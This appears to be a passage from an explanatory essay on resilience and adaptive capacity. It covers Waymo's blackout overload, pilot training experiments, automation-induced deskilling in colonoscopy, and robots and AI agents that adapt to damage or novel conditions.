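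The example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the San Francisco outage. With an average wait of 4.7 minutes, 800 cars would stop about 8,400 times an hour, over five times as many stoppages as Waymo recorded for the whole outage. The real overload must have been milder, briefer or limited to fewer cars. Waymo declined to tell the city the ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't put the actual staffing into the formula.

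The formula also assumes that the driving time between requests doesn't depend on the queue, but stopped cars cause congestion, which can create new problems for the cars behind them. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car first doesn't help, because it can't move until the car blocking it does. Smith suspected that the industry lacks good ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many, which could make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

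Sharing assistants makes sense on ordinary days because cars run into trouble at different times. In the example, 800 cars send an average of 13 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a team that can handle 30 a minute would almost never fall behind. But this calculation fails if one event gives every car the same problem at once. The shared team is then least available when the cars need it most, however well it has worked before.

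The same applies to fire stations that lend each other engines and to hospitals that accept each other's patients. Neighbors can share the risk of saturation, as Woods's fifth proposition holds, but only if one has spare capacity when another is overloaded, which may not be the case after an earthquake.

### Changing the numbers

The formula also shows what Waymo could have changed during the blackout. In the worst case in the table, removing the queue would have required one of three things:

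- taking about 590 of the 800 cars off the road, so that only 210 remained
- raising the number of assistants from 70 to about 267
- letting cars drive for at least 5.2 minutes between requests instead of one

Taking cars off the road is the quickest option if the company decides early, though it means giving up trips. Calling in almost 200 trained assistants on a Saturday evening is hardly realistic. Reducing the number of requests requires software that lets cars handle more situations without human help.

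Waymo chose mainly the last approach. It announced software updates that tell cars about a regional power outage, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce unnecessary requests, which are much like a novelty detector's false alarms. But it also removes a human check from some crossings, and a few of those checks may have prevented accidents. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to weigh this benefit against the risk.

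According to SFCTA, Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Triage doesn't increase how many requests the assistants can handle, but it can shorten the wait in urgent cases, such as when a car is blocking a fire truck. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing a line of communication would now always be open for large events. Waymo would not say when it would expand its capacity.

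Later events have tested Waymo's reserves, but not its software update for dark signals. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the fireworks. The city had planned for traffic and used a geofence, a digital boundary meant to keep robotaxis out of an area. Even so, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery. This time, the shortage was of tow trucks that could reach the cars. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours.

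Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in November 2026 in streets flooded by heavy rain. Flooding is a different problem from a blackout, so this tells us little about how the updated cars would handle another blackout. But these three disruptions had such different causes that preparing for each one separately is unlikely to be enough.

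### Coordination before saturation

The software in each robotaxi may choose an action that is reasonable for that car but still contributes to a traffic jam. Smith thinks this is hard to fix if developers treat every car as independent. The fleet's operator would have to coordinate the cars, for example by first moving the car that blocks the others, or by sending no more cars into an area where many have already stopped.

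Similar problems could affect other AI agents that share a resource, such as human supervisors or a backup server. In seminar slides, Woods (2025) asks how designers can make software agents cooperate during disruptions. His suggestions include diagrams that help people see what a group of agents will do next, tests of how well agents coordinate when interrupted, and having agents adapt before they reach saturation.

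A robotaxi company could adapt early by monitoring how fast requests for help are increasing, much as the model in the flight experiment monitored the change in remaining capacity. It could start taking cars off the road when the assistants reach half their capacity, which in the example would happen when each car needs help about every 11 minutes, before the wait has grown at all. The company would sometimes remove cars and lose fares on an evening when nothing serious happened. It would also need to act within minutes, because cars that have already stopped can't easily drive themselves to the depot.

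Even good coordination depends on communication, and mobile networks may fail along with the traffic signals, so each car needs something safe it can do without help. Smith has argued for years that the standard for classifying automated vehicles should set a minimum for what that is. A car meets his criterion for a high level of automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place to stop while it waits for assistance. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not may belong in a lower category. A car stopped at the curb may still need a person to restart it, but an ambulance can get past while it waits.

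## How adaptive capacity is trained and how it is lost

Spare people are a reserve only if they can still do the work. A hospital may have ten doctors on call but no reserve for an operation that none of them has performed in years. The crew of United 232 could draw on earlier practice in throttle steering and teamwork. Such abilities take a long time to build, and they can fade unnoticed because ordinary work rarely requires them.

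### Routine and adaptive expertise

In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out familiar tasks quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can change a procedure or invent a new one when conditions change. For example, two bakers may make equally good bread every morning, but if the mill delivers a different flour and the dough turns out too wet, the baker who understands how flour absorbs water can correct it, while the other can only follow the recipe more carefully.

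As with the two dispatch centers, you can't tell which baker is which on an ordinary day. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people tend to become adaptive experts when their work varies, when they can experiment without serious consequences if the result is bad, and when their colleagues value understanding as well as speed. Airline pilots have little room to experiment in flight, since a captain can't try out a new landing technique with 200 passengers on board. They have to do most of their experimenting in simulators, so their chance of becoming adaptive experts depends heavily on what they do there.

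### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) summarizes an experiment on simulator training published in 2013 by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the same form as in their training. All 18 responded correctly. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met before, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

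*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes an experiment that used three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. It reports that pilots took longer to respond when the event surprised them. The experimenters took no physiological measurements, so they couldn't separate the effect of surprise from that of startle.

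The pilots knew the right responses, because they had just given them. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out recognition. If an instructor announces a stall, the pilot practices recovering from it but not recognizing it. Landman and colleagues found a similar drop in their stall experiment.

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes surprising pilots. His experiment couldn't test that advice, since all the pilots had already had the usual training. To test it, researchers would have to train two groups differently and then surprise both.

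### Varied practice

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and five colleagues divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, and had them fly a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Every pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all, with the same number of engine failures and rudder failures.

Pilots in one group knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated nearly identical runs before moving on to the next kind of failure. In the other group, the failures alternated, and the timing, the wind and the failing side changed from run to run. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After the first run of the pair, they learned what had gone wrong and how to deal with it.

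The main test combined problems that the pilots had practiced only separately. At a new airport, the right engine gradually lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The stronger engine then turned and rolled the aircraft. Pilots can counter this with the rudder and ailerons, but below about 80 knots the air flowing over them was too slow for them to work well enough. A pilot who slowed down to land could therefore lose control, and adding power made the imbalance worse. Good solutions were to land fast or to descend steeply with little power, neither of which the pilots had practiced.

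The researchers also gave the pilots a surprise unrelated to the practice. From takeoff, the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed.

| Measure | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Combined failures: landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Combined failures: throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 56 percent | 19 percent |
| Combined failures: how well pilots said they understood events (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |
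| False airspeed: time to identify the fault | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |
| False airspeed: how well pilots said they understood events (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.0 |

In the combined test, four pilots from the predictable group lost control in the air and four came down outside the runway. Three in that group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which suggests they had learned a response without learning how thrust, speed and control were connected.

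During practice, pilots in the varied group had generally taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the less useful one.

The gain carried over to a new combination of familiar problems, but not measurably to a new kind of problem, the false airspeed. The varied group was 18 seconds faster on average on that test, but this could easily be chance, because with so few pilots the data are compatible with anything from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. Landman and her colleagues had expected no difference on this test and used it mainly to check that the groups were otherwise alike. Varied practice therefore helped these pilots do more with principles they had learned, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

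Because the researchers tested the pilots right after practice, they couldn't tell how long the benefit lasts. They also changed several things at once, so we don't know whether the variety, the mixed order or the lack of warnings helped most. In an interview with PsyPost (2018) shortly before the study came out, Landman said it was still unclear whether pilots need to be surprised or put under stress during training.

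Programs that try to teach resilience as a general personal quality have had weaker results. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of such workplace programs. Soon after the training, the effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which puts the average participant ahead of about 60 percent of people without the training. By the later follow-up, the effect had shrunk to 0.07, which puts the average participant ahead of about 53 percent. "Resilience" in these programs means coping with stress, so we can learn little from these figures about flying a damaged aircraft, but they do suggest that a single course is not enough.

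### Bainbridge's ironies

People can lose the practice they get on the job when a machine takes over the work. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they automate only the parts they know how to automate. They leave people with the rest, which includes stepping in when the machine can't handle a situation. People then have to deal with the hardest cases without the practice they used to get from the easy ones.

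Bainbridge argues that automation can weaken both operators' manual skill and their understanding of the plant. An operator who used to run a plant smoothly by hand may, after months of watching a computer do it, make clumsy corrections that cause the plant to oscillate. Operators also learn how the plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so those who only watch have less knowledge to draw on when they must diagnose a fault. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than the old manual job required.

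She also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire the skills of the first. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by hand, and the plant benefited from that experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs human help least often, may require the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for a company that bought it to save on staff.

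Airline crews do make the kinds of errors that Bainbridge's argument predicts. Flight Safety Foundation lists some, such as not noticing that the autopilot had disconnected, letting airspeed drop, and recovering incorrectly from an unusual attitude. But the list gives no frequencies and doesn't compare crews who often fly by hand with crews who seldom do, so it can't show that lack of practice caused the errors. Measuring the same people's unaided work before and after automation arrived would give better evidence.

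### The Polish endoscopists

Doctors in Poland provided such a measurement. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three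 months after.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4 percent |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4 percent |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, the doctors didn't find adenomas more often than before it was introduced. If the researchers had compared only the examinations from the second period, AI would have appeared to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided group are already used to having its help.

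The patients may have differed between the two periods, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, weeks after the centers introduced the AI. The centers used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for missing information. For over a third of the patients, they had no record of why the examination took place, and they had no record of how long the doctors had spent looking.

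Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had started high. Chance tends to produce this pattern, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary period. Chance could explain why rates fell more at some centers than at others, but it explains the overall fall only if the whole group had happened to do unusually well before the AI arrived.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have searched less attentively, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, rather than lost any skill. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors' abilities would hardly change within a few months, so the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result. The same reasoning makes it doubtful that the doctors forgot how to recognize an adenoma. If they only became less attentive, they could probably recover faster than if they had lost a skill.

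### Attempts to replicate the result

A Japanese group led by Okumura reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, published with their study, reports that the group followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of examinations improved, both with and without AI, while the others stayed about the same.

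Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months. But the study took place at a single center, and the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly attributes the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were very experienced.

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The Polish result looks more like a warning that warrants further study than an established effect. A randomized trial that switched doctors between long periods with and without AI could settle much of the question.

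### When good advice turns bad

People who have lost no skill can also perform badly if they follow a machine that has stopped being reliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed five experiments with 1,074 participants. In one, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80 to 20 percent after 20 of the 30 rounds.

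Just before the change, this group chose a good move 70 percent of the time. In the next five rounds, this fell to 21 percent, about what one would expect if they had kept following the AI's suggestions. In the last five rounds, it rose to 33 percent. Participants also chose a move before seeing the advice, and these first choices showed no comparable drop, so their chess had not become worse. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough for the comparison, only about four got back to 90 percent of their previous level.

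Two of the experiments, both from 2025, mixed a few wrong recommendations in with correct ones. In one, a task about art, people were right 51 percent of the time before they saw the wrong advice and 34 percent afterwards. In the other, professionals with an average of over 15 years' experience in dermatology fell from 51 to 44 percent. Their expertise may have limited the drop, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

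Telling people to be more skeptical is not an easy remedy. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was correct. In another experiment, a tutorial improved people's judgment of their own performance but not their handling of wrong advice. People need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and for that they have to know something about the subject themselves.

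These experiments lasted for dozens of decisions rather than years, so they can't show whether habitual AI users would recover more slowly than the chess players. Slower recovery seems likely if those users have stopped forming an opinion before they look at the AI's.

### Why slack disappears

Organizations can lose adaptive capacity by cutting slack, even when no individual forgets anything. Slack is time, staff, equipment or money beyond what current work requires, such as the spare hour in which a nurse teaches a new colleague, or a second engineer who knows an old system. It looks idle on most days, and a manager under pressure to save money can see its cost but not its benefit.

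Suppose a reserve team is needed on average once in 20 years, and managers usually stay in their jobs for three. The chance that the team isn't needed during those three years is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. So about six in seven managers who abolish the team will leave with lower costs and an unblemished record, while the other will be blamed for the same decision.

Training is easy to cut for the same reason. Petitt (2018), in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, describes an alternative training program that lets US airlines design and shorten their own courses, provided their pilots still meet the required standard. Hollnagel's objection to Safety-I applies here too because, as Petitt points out, an airline that counts only accidents has no figures to justify more training. How the standard is tested also matters, because a pilot can pass a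 predictable test and still be unable to recognize the same emergency in another form.

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily create slack either. Woods and others describe a "law of stretched systems," by which organizations use any spare capacity to produce more. The Polish centers did this when the screening program stopped, and the patients on their waiting lists presumably benefited. Slack is hard to defend because it usually disappears for good reasons like this one.

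### Causing failures on purpose

Some organizations replace the missing experience by creating failures themselves. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a working system to see whether the rest keeps working. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers while engineers are at work. Netflix later practiced losing an entire region of the cloud service it runs on.

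In September 2015, part of Amazon's cloud failed in one region. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its exercises. This is the company's own account of one event, and Netflix might have done well without them.

Losing a server is a foreseen fault, so a system that survives Chaos Monkey has mainly shown robustness. The engineers may gain something broader because, like the pilots in the varied group, they don't know in advance what will break and have to work back from symptoms to a cause. The exercises are also risky because an injected fault can spread further than intended. A software company can accept that risk more easily than a hospital, where staff would have to practice on a simulator or with equipment that no patient is using.

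Incident reviews are meant to draw lessons from unplanned failures. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 published reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, which together listed 50 lessons. One team learned that a data storage method its engineers found convenient also let a single change cause damage far from where it was made. In another incident, which closely fits Bainbridge's argument, the automation failed and staff struggled to restore the service by hand. The company concluded that automating such tasks had eroded the staff's knowledge.

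A lesson in a report may change nothing. Only 29 of the 50 lessons had a planned action attached, though some companies may have recorded their plans elsewhere. Sillito and Pope describe engineers talking over lunch after a failure that had affected millions of users. The lesson in their official report was that changes to settings deserve the same care as changes to code, but the engineers couldn't agree on what that meant in practice, and similar changes kept causing incidents. The study doesn't measure whether reviews make later failures rarer or shorter. To find out, researchers would have to follow teams over several years and see which lessons changed how they worked.

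### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest way to maintain a skill is to do some of the work by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest that less experienced workers should regularly do tasks without AI, so that their employer can see whether they are learning or only appear to be. The drawback is worse results whenever the AI is better. If AI raises the share of examinations that find an adenoma from 28.4 to 34 percent, doing 100 examinations without it means missing adenomas in about six more patients.

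Manual work may also not be enough to maintain skill. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did 47 percent of the examinations without AI, far more unaided practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their detection rate without AI was still lower than before. If AI caused the decline, the doctors needed something other than repetition. They may have needed feedback, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out. The AI could review a recording afterwards and point out what the doctor missed.

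Rotation moves people between automated and manual jobs so that more of them stay in practice, but each person gets less of it. If a plant has 100 hours of manual work a year, sharing it among 20 operators instead of five cuts each operator's practice from 20 hours to five. The plant then has more people who can help in an emergency, but each has less experience. Rotation works best where there is enough manual work to share, and successful automation tends to leave too little.

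Varied simulation has the best experimental support of the three. It need not take longer, since both of Landman's groups flew for about the same time. But someone has to design the scenarios, and pilots will perform worse during practice. Regulators also require standard scenarios in official tests so that every pilot faces the same standard. Airlines could keep these for the tests and vary the training, but each airline's training time is essentially fixed, so an hour of surprises replaces an hour of something else. Nearly everyone NASA researchers consulted about emergency training raised the problem of limited time. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of.

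### Do lost skills matter?

If automation does a job better than people, the loss of their skill may be acceptable. Few people today can navigate a ship by the stars, yet shipping is safer than when that skill was common. This is a reasonable objection, and the colonoscopy figures can illustrate what it depends on.

Let a be the detection rate with AI, u₀ the unaided rate before AI arrived, u₁ the unaided rate afterwards, and s the share of examinations that doctors still do without AI. The overall rate is then

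(1 − s) × a + s × u₁,

and if AI improves on the old rate at all, patients are better off overall as long as

s < (a − u₀) / (a − u₁).

The review *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by a relative 20 percent. That increase would raise the Polish doctors' old rate of 28.4 percent to 34.1 percent. Even if their unaided rate fell to 22.4 percent, their average would still be higher than before AI unless they worked without it in almost half of all examinations. In a hospital where the AI is off only 1 percent of the time, the lost skill would hardly affect the average.

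The answer changes if detection rates in the trials' comparison groups had already declined. A 20 percent gain on a rate of 22.4 percent gives 26.9 percent, which is less than the doctors achieved before they had AI. The rate observed in Poland with the AI on was lower still, at 25.3 percent. On those figures, AI would reduce detection no matter how rarely it was off. The disagreement is therefore more about which unaided rate to start from than about the value of skill. Detection is also only a proxy for patient outcomes. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional adenomas found with AI are very small, and no randomized trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

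An average can also hide the cases that people have to handle alone. The formula treats examinations without AI as if they were like the others, but automation often hands a task to a person precisely because it is difficult. Whether that matters depends on what happens when the automation stops working. Losing the skill of elevator operators does no harm because a faulty elevator stops and its brakes hold, but when an airliner's autopilot disconnects over the ocean, the pilot has to be able to fly the plane.

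Colonoscopy lies between the two. If the AI breaks down, the hospital can postpone most examinations until it is repaired. If the AI keeps running but begins to miss adenomas, perhaps after a faulty update, examinations will continue as usual unless a doctor notices the missed ones.

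## Building and testing AI systems that adapt

The loss of human skill would matter less if machines could handle the unforeseen cases that operators now handle. Engineers try to give machines this ability in four main ways. They can train a system on a wide range of simulated conditions, train it to adjust to what has just happened, have it search or plan when it meets a problem, or let it keep learning after it goes into service. Walking robots are useful for studying this ability because researchers can easily disable a leg and see whether the robot still walks.

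### Training on many variations

In a simulation, engineers can change a robot's weight, the friction of the floor or the strength of the motors each time the robot's controller practices, a method called domain randomization. A controller that practices under one set of conditions may learn movements that work only under those conditions. If it practices under thousands, it scores well only if its movements work in most of them. The method resembles the varied practice that helped Landman's pilots.

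The variations can include failures. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a controller that learned to keep a 68-kilogram, four-legged robot walking when a joint suddenly loses power. The robot's sensors don't report the fault, so the controller has to infer it from how the robot moves. The researchers tested it on uneven ground in simulation, but only on flat ground with the real robot.

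The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the variations. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that robustness to a predefined set of faults doesn't fully protect a robot against failures outside its training. Domain randomization mainly enlarges the competence envelope. A robot that has trained with dead motors may also cope with a weak one, but it could still fail if a rope tangled around two of its legs.

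### Searching for a new way to walk

A robot can also look for a solution after it is damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot this ability without programming a plan for any particular type of damage.

Before the robot went into use, a computer simulated millions of gaits for the intact robot. It grouped them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, in steps of 25 percentage points, and kept the fastest gait of each kind. With five possible values for each of six legs, there were 5⁶, or 15,625, possible kinds of gait. The finished map contained about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

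When the damaged robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its actual speed with a camera. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits as well. After the first trial, the correction is approximately

new p_j = p_j + w × (m − p_i),

where p_i is the predicted speed of the gait it tried, m the measured speed, p_j the prediction for another gait, and w a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more similar the two gaits are. Suppose the robot expected 0.30 meters per second and measured 0.05. For a similar gait with w at 0.8, the prediction falls from 0.28 to 0.08. For a very different gait with w at 0.1, it falls only from 0.25 to about 0.23, so the robot has reason to try that one next. A single failure can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits, such as those that put weight on a missing leg. The search ends when a gait reaches more than 90 percent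 of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (meters per second) | Gait found by the search (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With these four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to recover. It lost between a quarter and about half of its undamaged speed. It did not need to identify which leg was broken, much as the crew of Qantas 32 could land without understanding every fault.

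The method depends on the map containing a gait that still works and on the robot tolerating a few failures. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) notes that the search starts only after the damage, and that the robot may perform poorly during the first trials. It recommends starting with a gait whose performance drops less when a leg fails, even if another gait is better for the intact robot.

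A trial can also leave the robot in a worse position for the next one. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated a six-legged robot without returning it to its starting position between trials. After up to ten short trials, the robot walked for three seconds with the gait it had chosen. Kim scored this walk from 0 to 1 for speed, direction, energy use and stability. The new method accounts for how well each gait is likely to hold up for longer, because a gait that works for one second may not work for ten.

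Over 108 tasks, the new method scored on average 0.106 higher than a simpler search modelled on that of Cully and colleagues, and 0.086 higher than a robot that didn't try to adapt. The simpler search therefore scored about 0.02 lower than no adaptation, and it ended in very poor walking about 10 percentage points more often. This doesn't refute the earlier work, because the difference in average score could be chance and Kim's simpler search chose from only 24 gaits. But it suggests that engineers should always compare an adaptive system with one that doesn't adapt.

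### Adapting from the last few seconds

LocoFormer, a controller from the robotics company Skild AI, adapts without an explicit search. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained it in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The controller receives a record of its recent commands and their effects. In a typical configuration, it can use information from up to 18 seconds earlier. If a command to bend a knee has no effect, that fact is in the record and can change the next command. The numbers inside the neural network stay the same, so the robot doesn't permanently learn anything.

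During training, the record continued from one attempt to the next, and the score was the total over several attempts. A movement that made the robot fall could still raise the total score if it provided information that improved later attempts.

The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had not trained on. On average, it covered 96 percent of the distance to its target at first and 98 percent after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained specifically for each robot covered 99 percent. Another type of network with the same varied training covered only 37 percent, so varied training alone was not enough.

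They then changed real robots in ways the training had not included. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward at first but walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move forward. (A caption in the same paper gives the time as "tens of seconds.") A two-legged robot without ankles fell on its first attempt but walked on its third.

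These demonstrations come closer to resilience than responding to a listed fault, because the controller worked outside the range of its training. But Liu and colleagues present them as examples and don't report how many attempts failed. The times are shorter than the 66 seconds Cully's robot needed, but the robots and injuries were too different for a fair comparison. Training took 500 times as much computing power as training for a single robot, and people had to design the range of simulated bodies by hand. For other jobs, such as running a chemical plant, a realistic range of simulated problems may be much harder to design.

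### Planning with a model that can change

Some systems plan their actions using an explicit model of their situation. When a fact changes, they can update the model and plan again without retraining. A navigation app does this when it receives a report that a road is closed.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, built for the board game Monopoly. Before each move, the agent uses its cash, the rents and the odds of the dice to estimate what each option is worth. If the rent for a hotel changes, it uses the new rent in its next decisions. It looks only one move ahead because dice and opponents quickly make longer plans useless.

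Under the original rules, the agent won 76 percent of its games against three simple opponents. After difficult changes to values such as rents, it won 62 percent. When evaluators introduced difficult new kinds of property or action, it won only 29 percent, little more than the 25 percent expected for each of four equal players. A competing agent won 43 percent under the same conditions. The model could easily be updated with a new rent, but it had no way to represent a new kind of action.

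### Learning after deployment

A system can also keep adjusting its neural network while it is in use. It acts, compares the result with its goal, changes the network slightly and tries again. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested this with puzzles based on the video game Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at targets. They changed something about the game and compared three versions of the same agent with people. One version did not change after training, one kept learning, and one had an additional component for adapting to novelty.

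| What changed | Fixed agent | Agent that keeps learning | Agent with added component | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 65 percent | 66 percent | 79 percent | 95 percent |
| Other agents in the game | 6 percent | 21 percent | 73 percent | 85 percent |
| Interactions | 10 percent | 24 percent | 75 percent | 69 percent |
| Relations | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 97 percent |
| Environment | 0 percent | 0 percent | 1 percent | 92 percent |

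The figures are the shares of puzzles solved at the end of each series, after the player had time to adapt. Continued learning helped in some cases, and the added component helped much more. With the last two kinds of change, however, the agents almost never succeeded, perhaps because they never solved a puzzle they could have learned from. The comparison favored the agents. They had 40 puzzles with each change, while people had four, and the researchers told the agents when the change occurred. Newer agents may do much better.

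Learning during operation is risky in safety-critical work. An agent may lose an old skill while it acquires a new one, or learn the wrong lesson from misleading feedback. Each change also makes the system different from the one engineers tested. A company can avoid this by collecting data from its machines, retraining the software centrally and testing it before release. Waymo's software update after the San Francisco blackout may help its cars in future blackouts, but this process is too slow to help during the event that prompts the update.

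### A simple controller as a backup

Engineers can use a learned controller they don't fully understand if a simpler one can take over. In a Simplex architecture, the learned controller normally runs the machine, and the backup is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still reach a safe state if it took over after the next action. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the backup before that action.

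For a delivery vehicle, the safe state might be standing still. The distance d to an obstacle then has to be greater than

v × t + v² / (2 × b),

where v is the speed, t the time the switch takes, and b the rate at which the brakes slow the vehicle. At 15 meters per second, with t at 0.2 seconds and b at 5 meters per second squared, the monitor has to switch at least 25.5 meters before the obstacle. It doesn't need to know why the learned controller is driving toward it.

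This guarantee depends on the assumptions in the formula. If the road is icy and b is only 1, the vehicle needs 115.5 meters to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road will switch far too late, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at more than 13 meters per second. The design protects against errors by the learned controller, but unexpected conditions can invalidate the proof for the simple controller.

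The design also needs a safe state that the machine can reach in time. An airliner over the ocean may be an hour or more from a runway, so its backup has to navigate, manage fuel and land. A backup that does all this is no longer simple, although simplicity was the reason for trusting it. Even stopping isn't always safe, because a stopped vehicle can block emergency vehicles, as the robotaxis in San Francisco did.

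Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that a 2024 ISO report on AI in safety functions covers non-AI protections around AI-controlled equipment. Another ISO document covers handing control from one controller to another and checking that the handover works.

### Testing with hidden novelties

A test of adaptation is useful only if developers haven't prepared their system for the exact problem. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this in SAIL-ON, its program on AI and novelty. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the program focused on events that violate a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world. This is close to the definition of surprise used here.

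The Monopoly agent took part in this program. Independent evaluators ran trials of 100 games each. At some point in each trial they changed a rule and kept the change until the trial ended. The developers didn't know what would change or when. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 such novelties. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed, and the evaluators separately measured how well it played afterwards.

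A detection counted only if the agent had not already raised a false alarm earlier in the trial. SAIL-ON-style tests such as NovPhy measure recovery by both the final success rate and the average success rate since the change. Suppose two agents fail every task at first and then succeed in 90 percent, but one needs five tasks to adapt and the other 25. Over 40 tasks, the faster agent averages 79 percent and the slower one 34 percent. In an emergency, this difference could matter more than the final rate.

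The Monopoly results show why detection and recovery need separate scores. The agent correctly detected only 32 percent of the difficult changes to the board's layout, yet won 82 percent of the games that followed them. It detected 48 percent of the difficult new kinds of property or action, but won only 29 percent of the games that followed. An agent may cope with a change it hasn't noticed because its usual method still works, or it may notice a change and not know how to respond.

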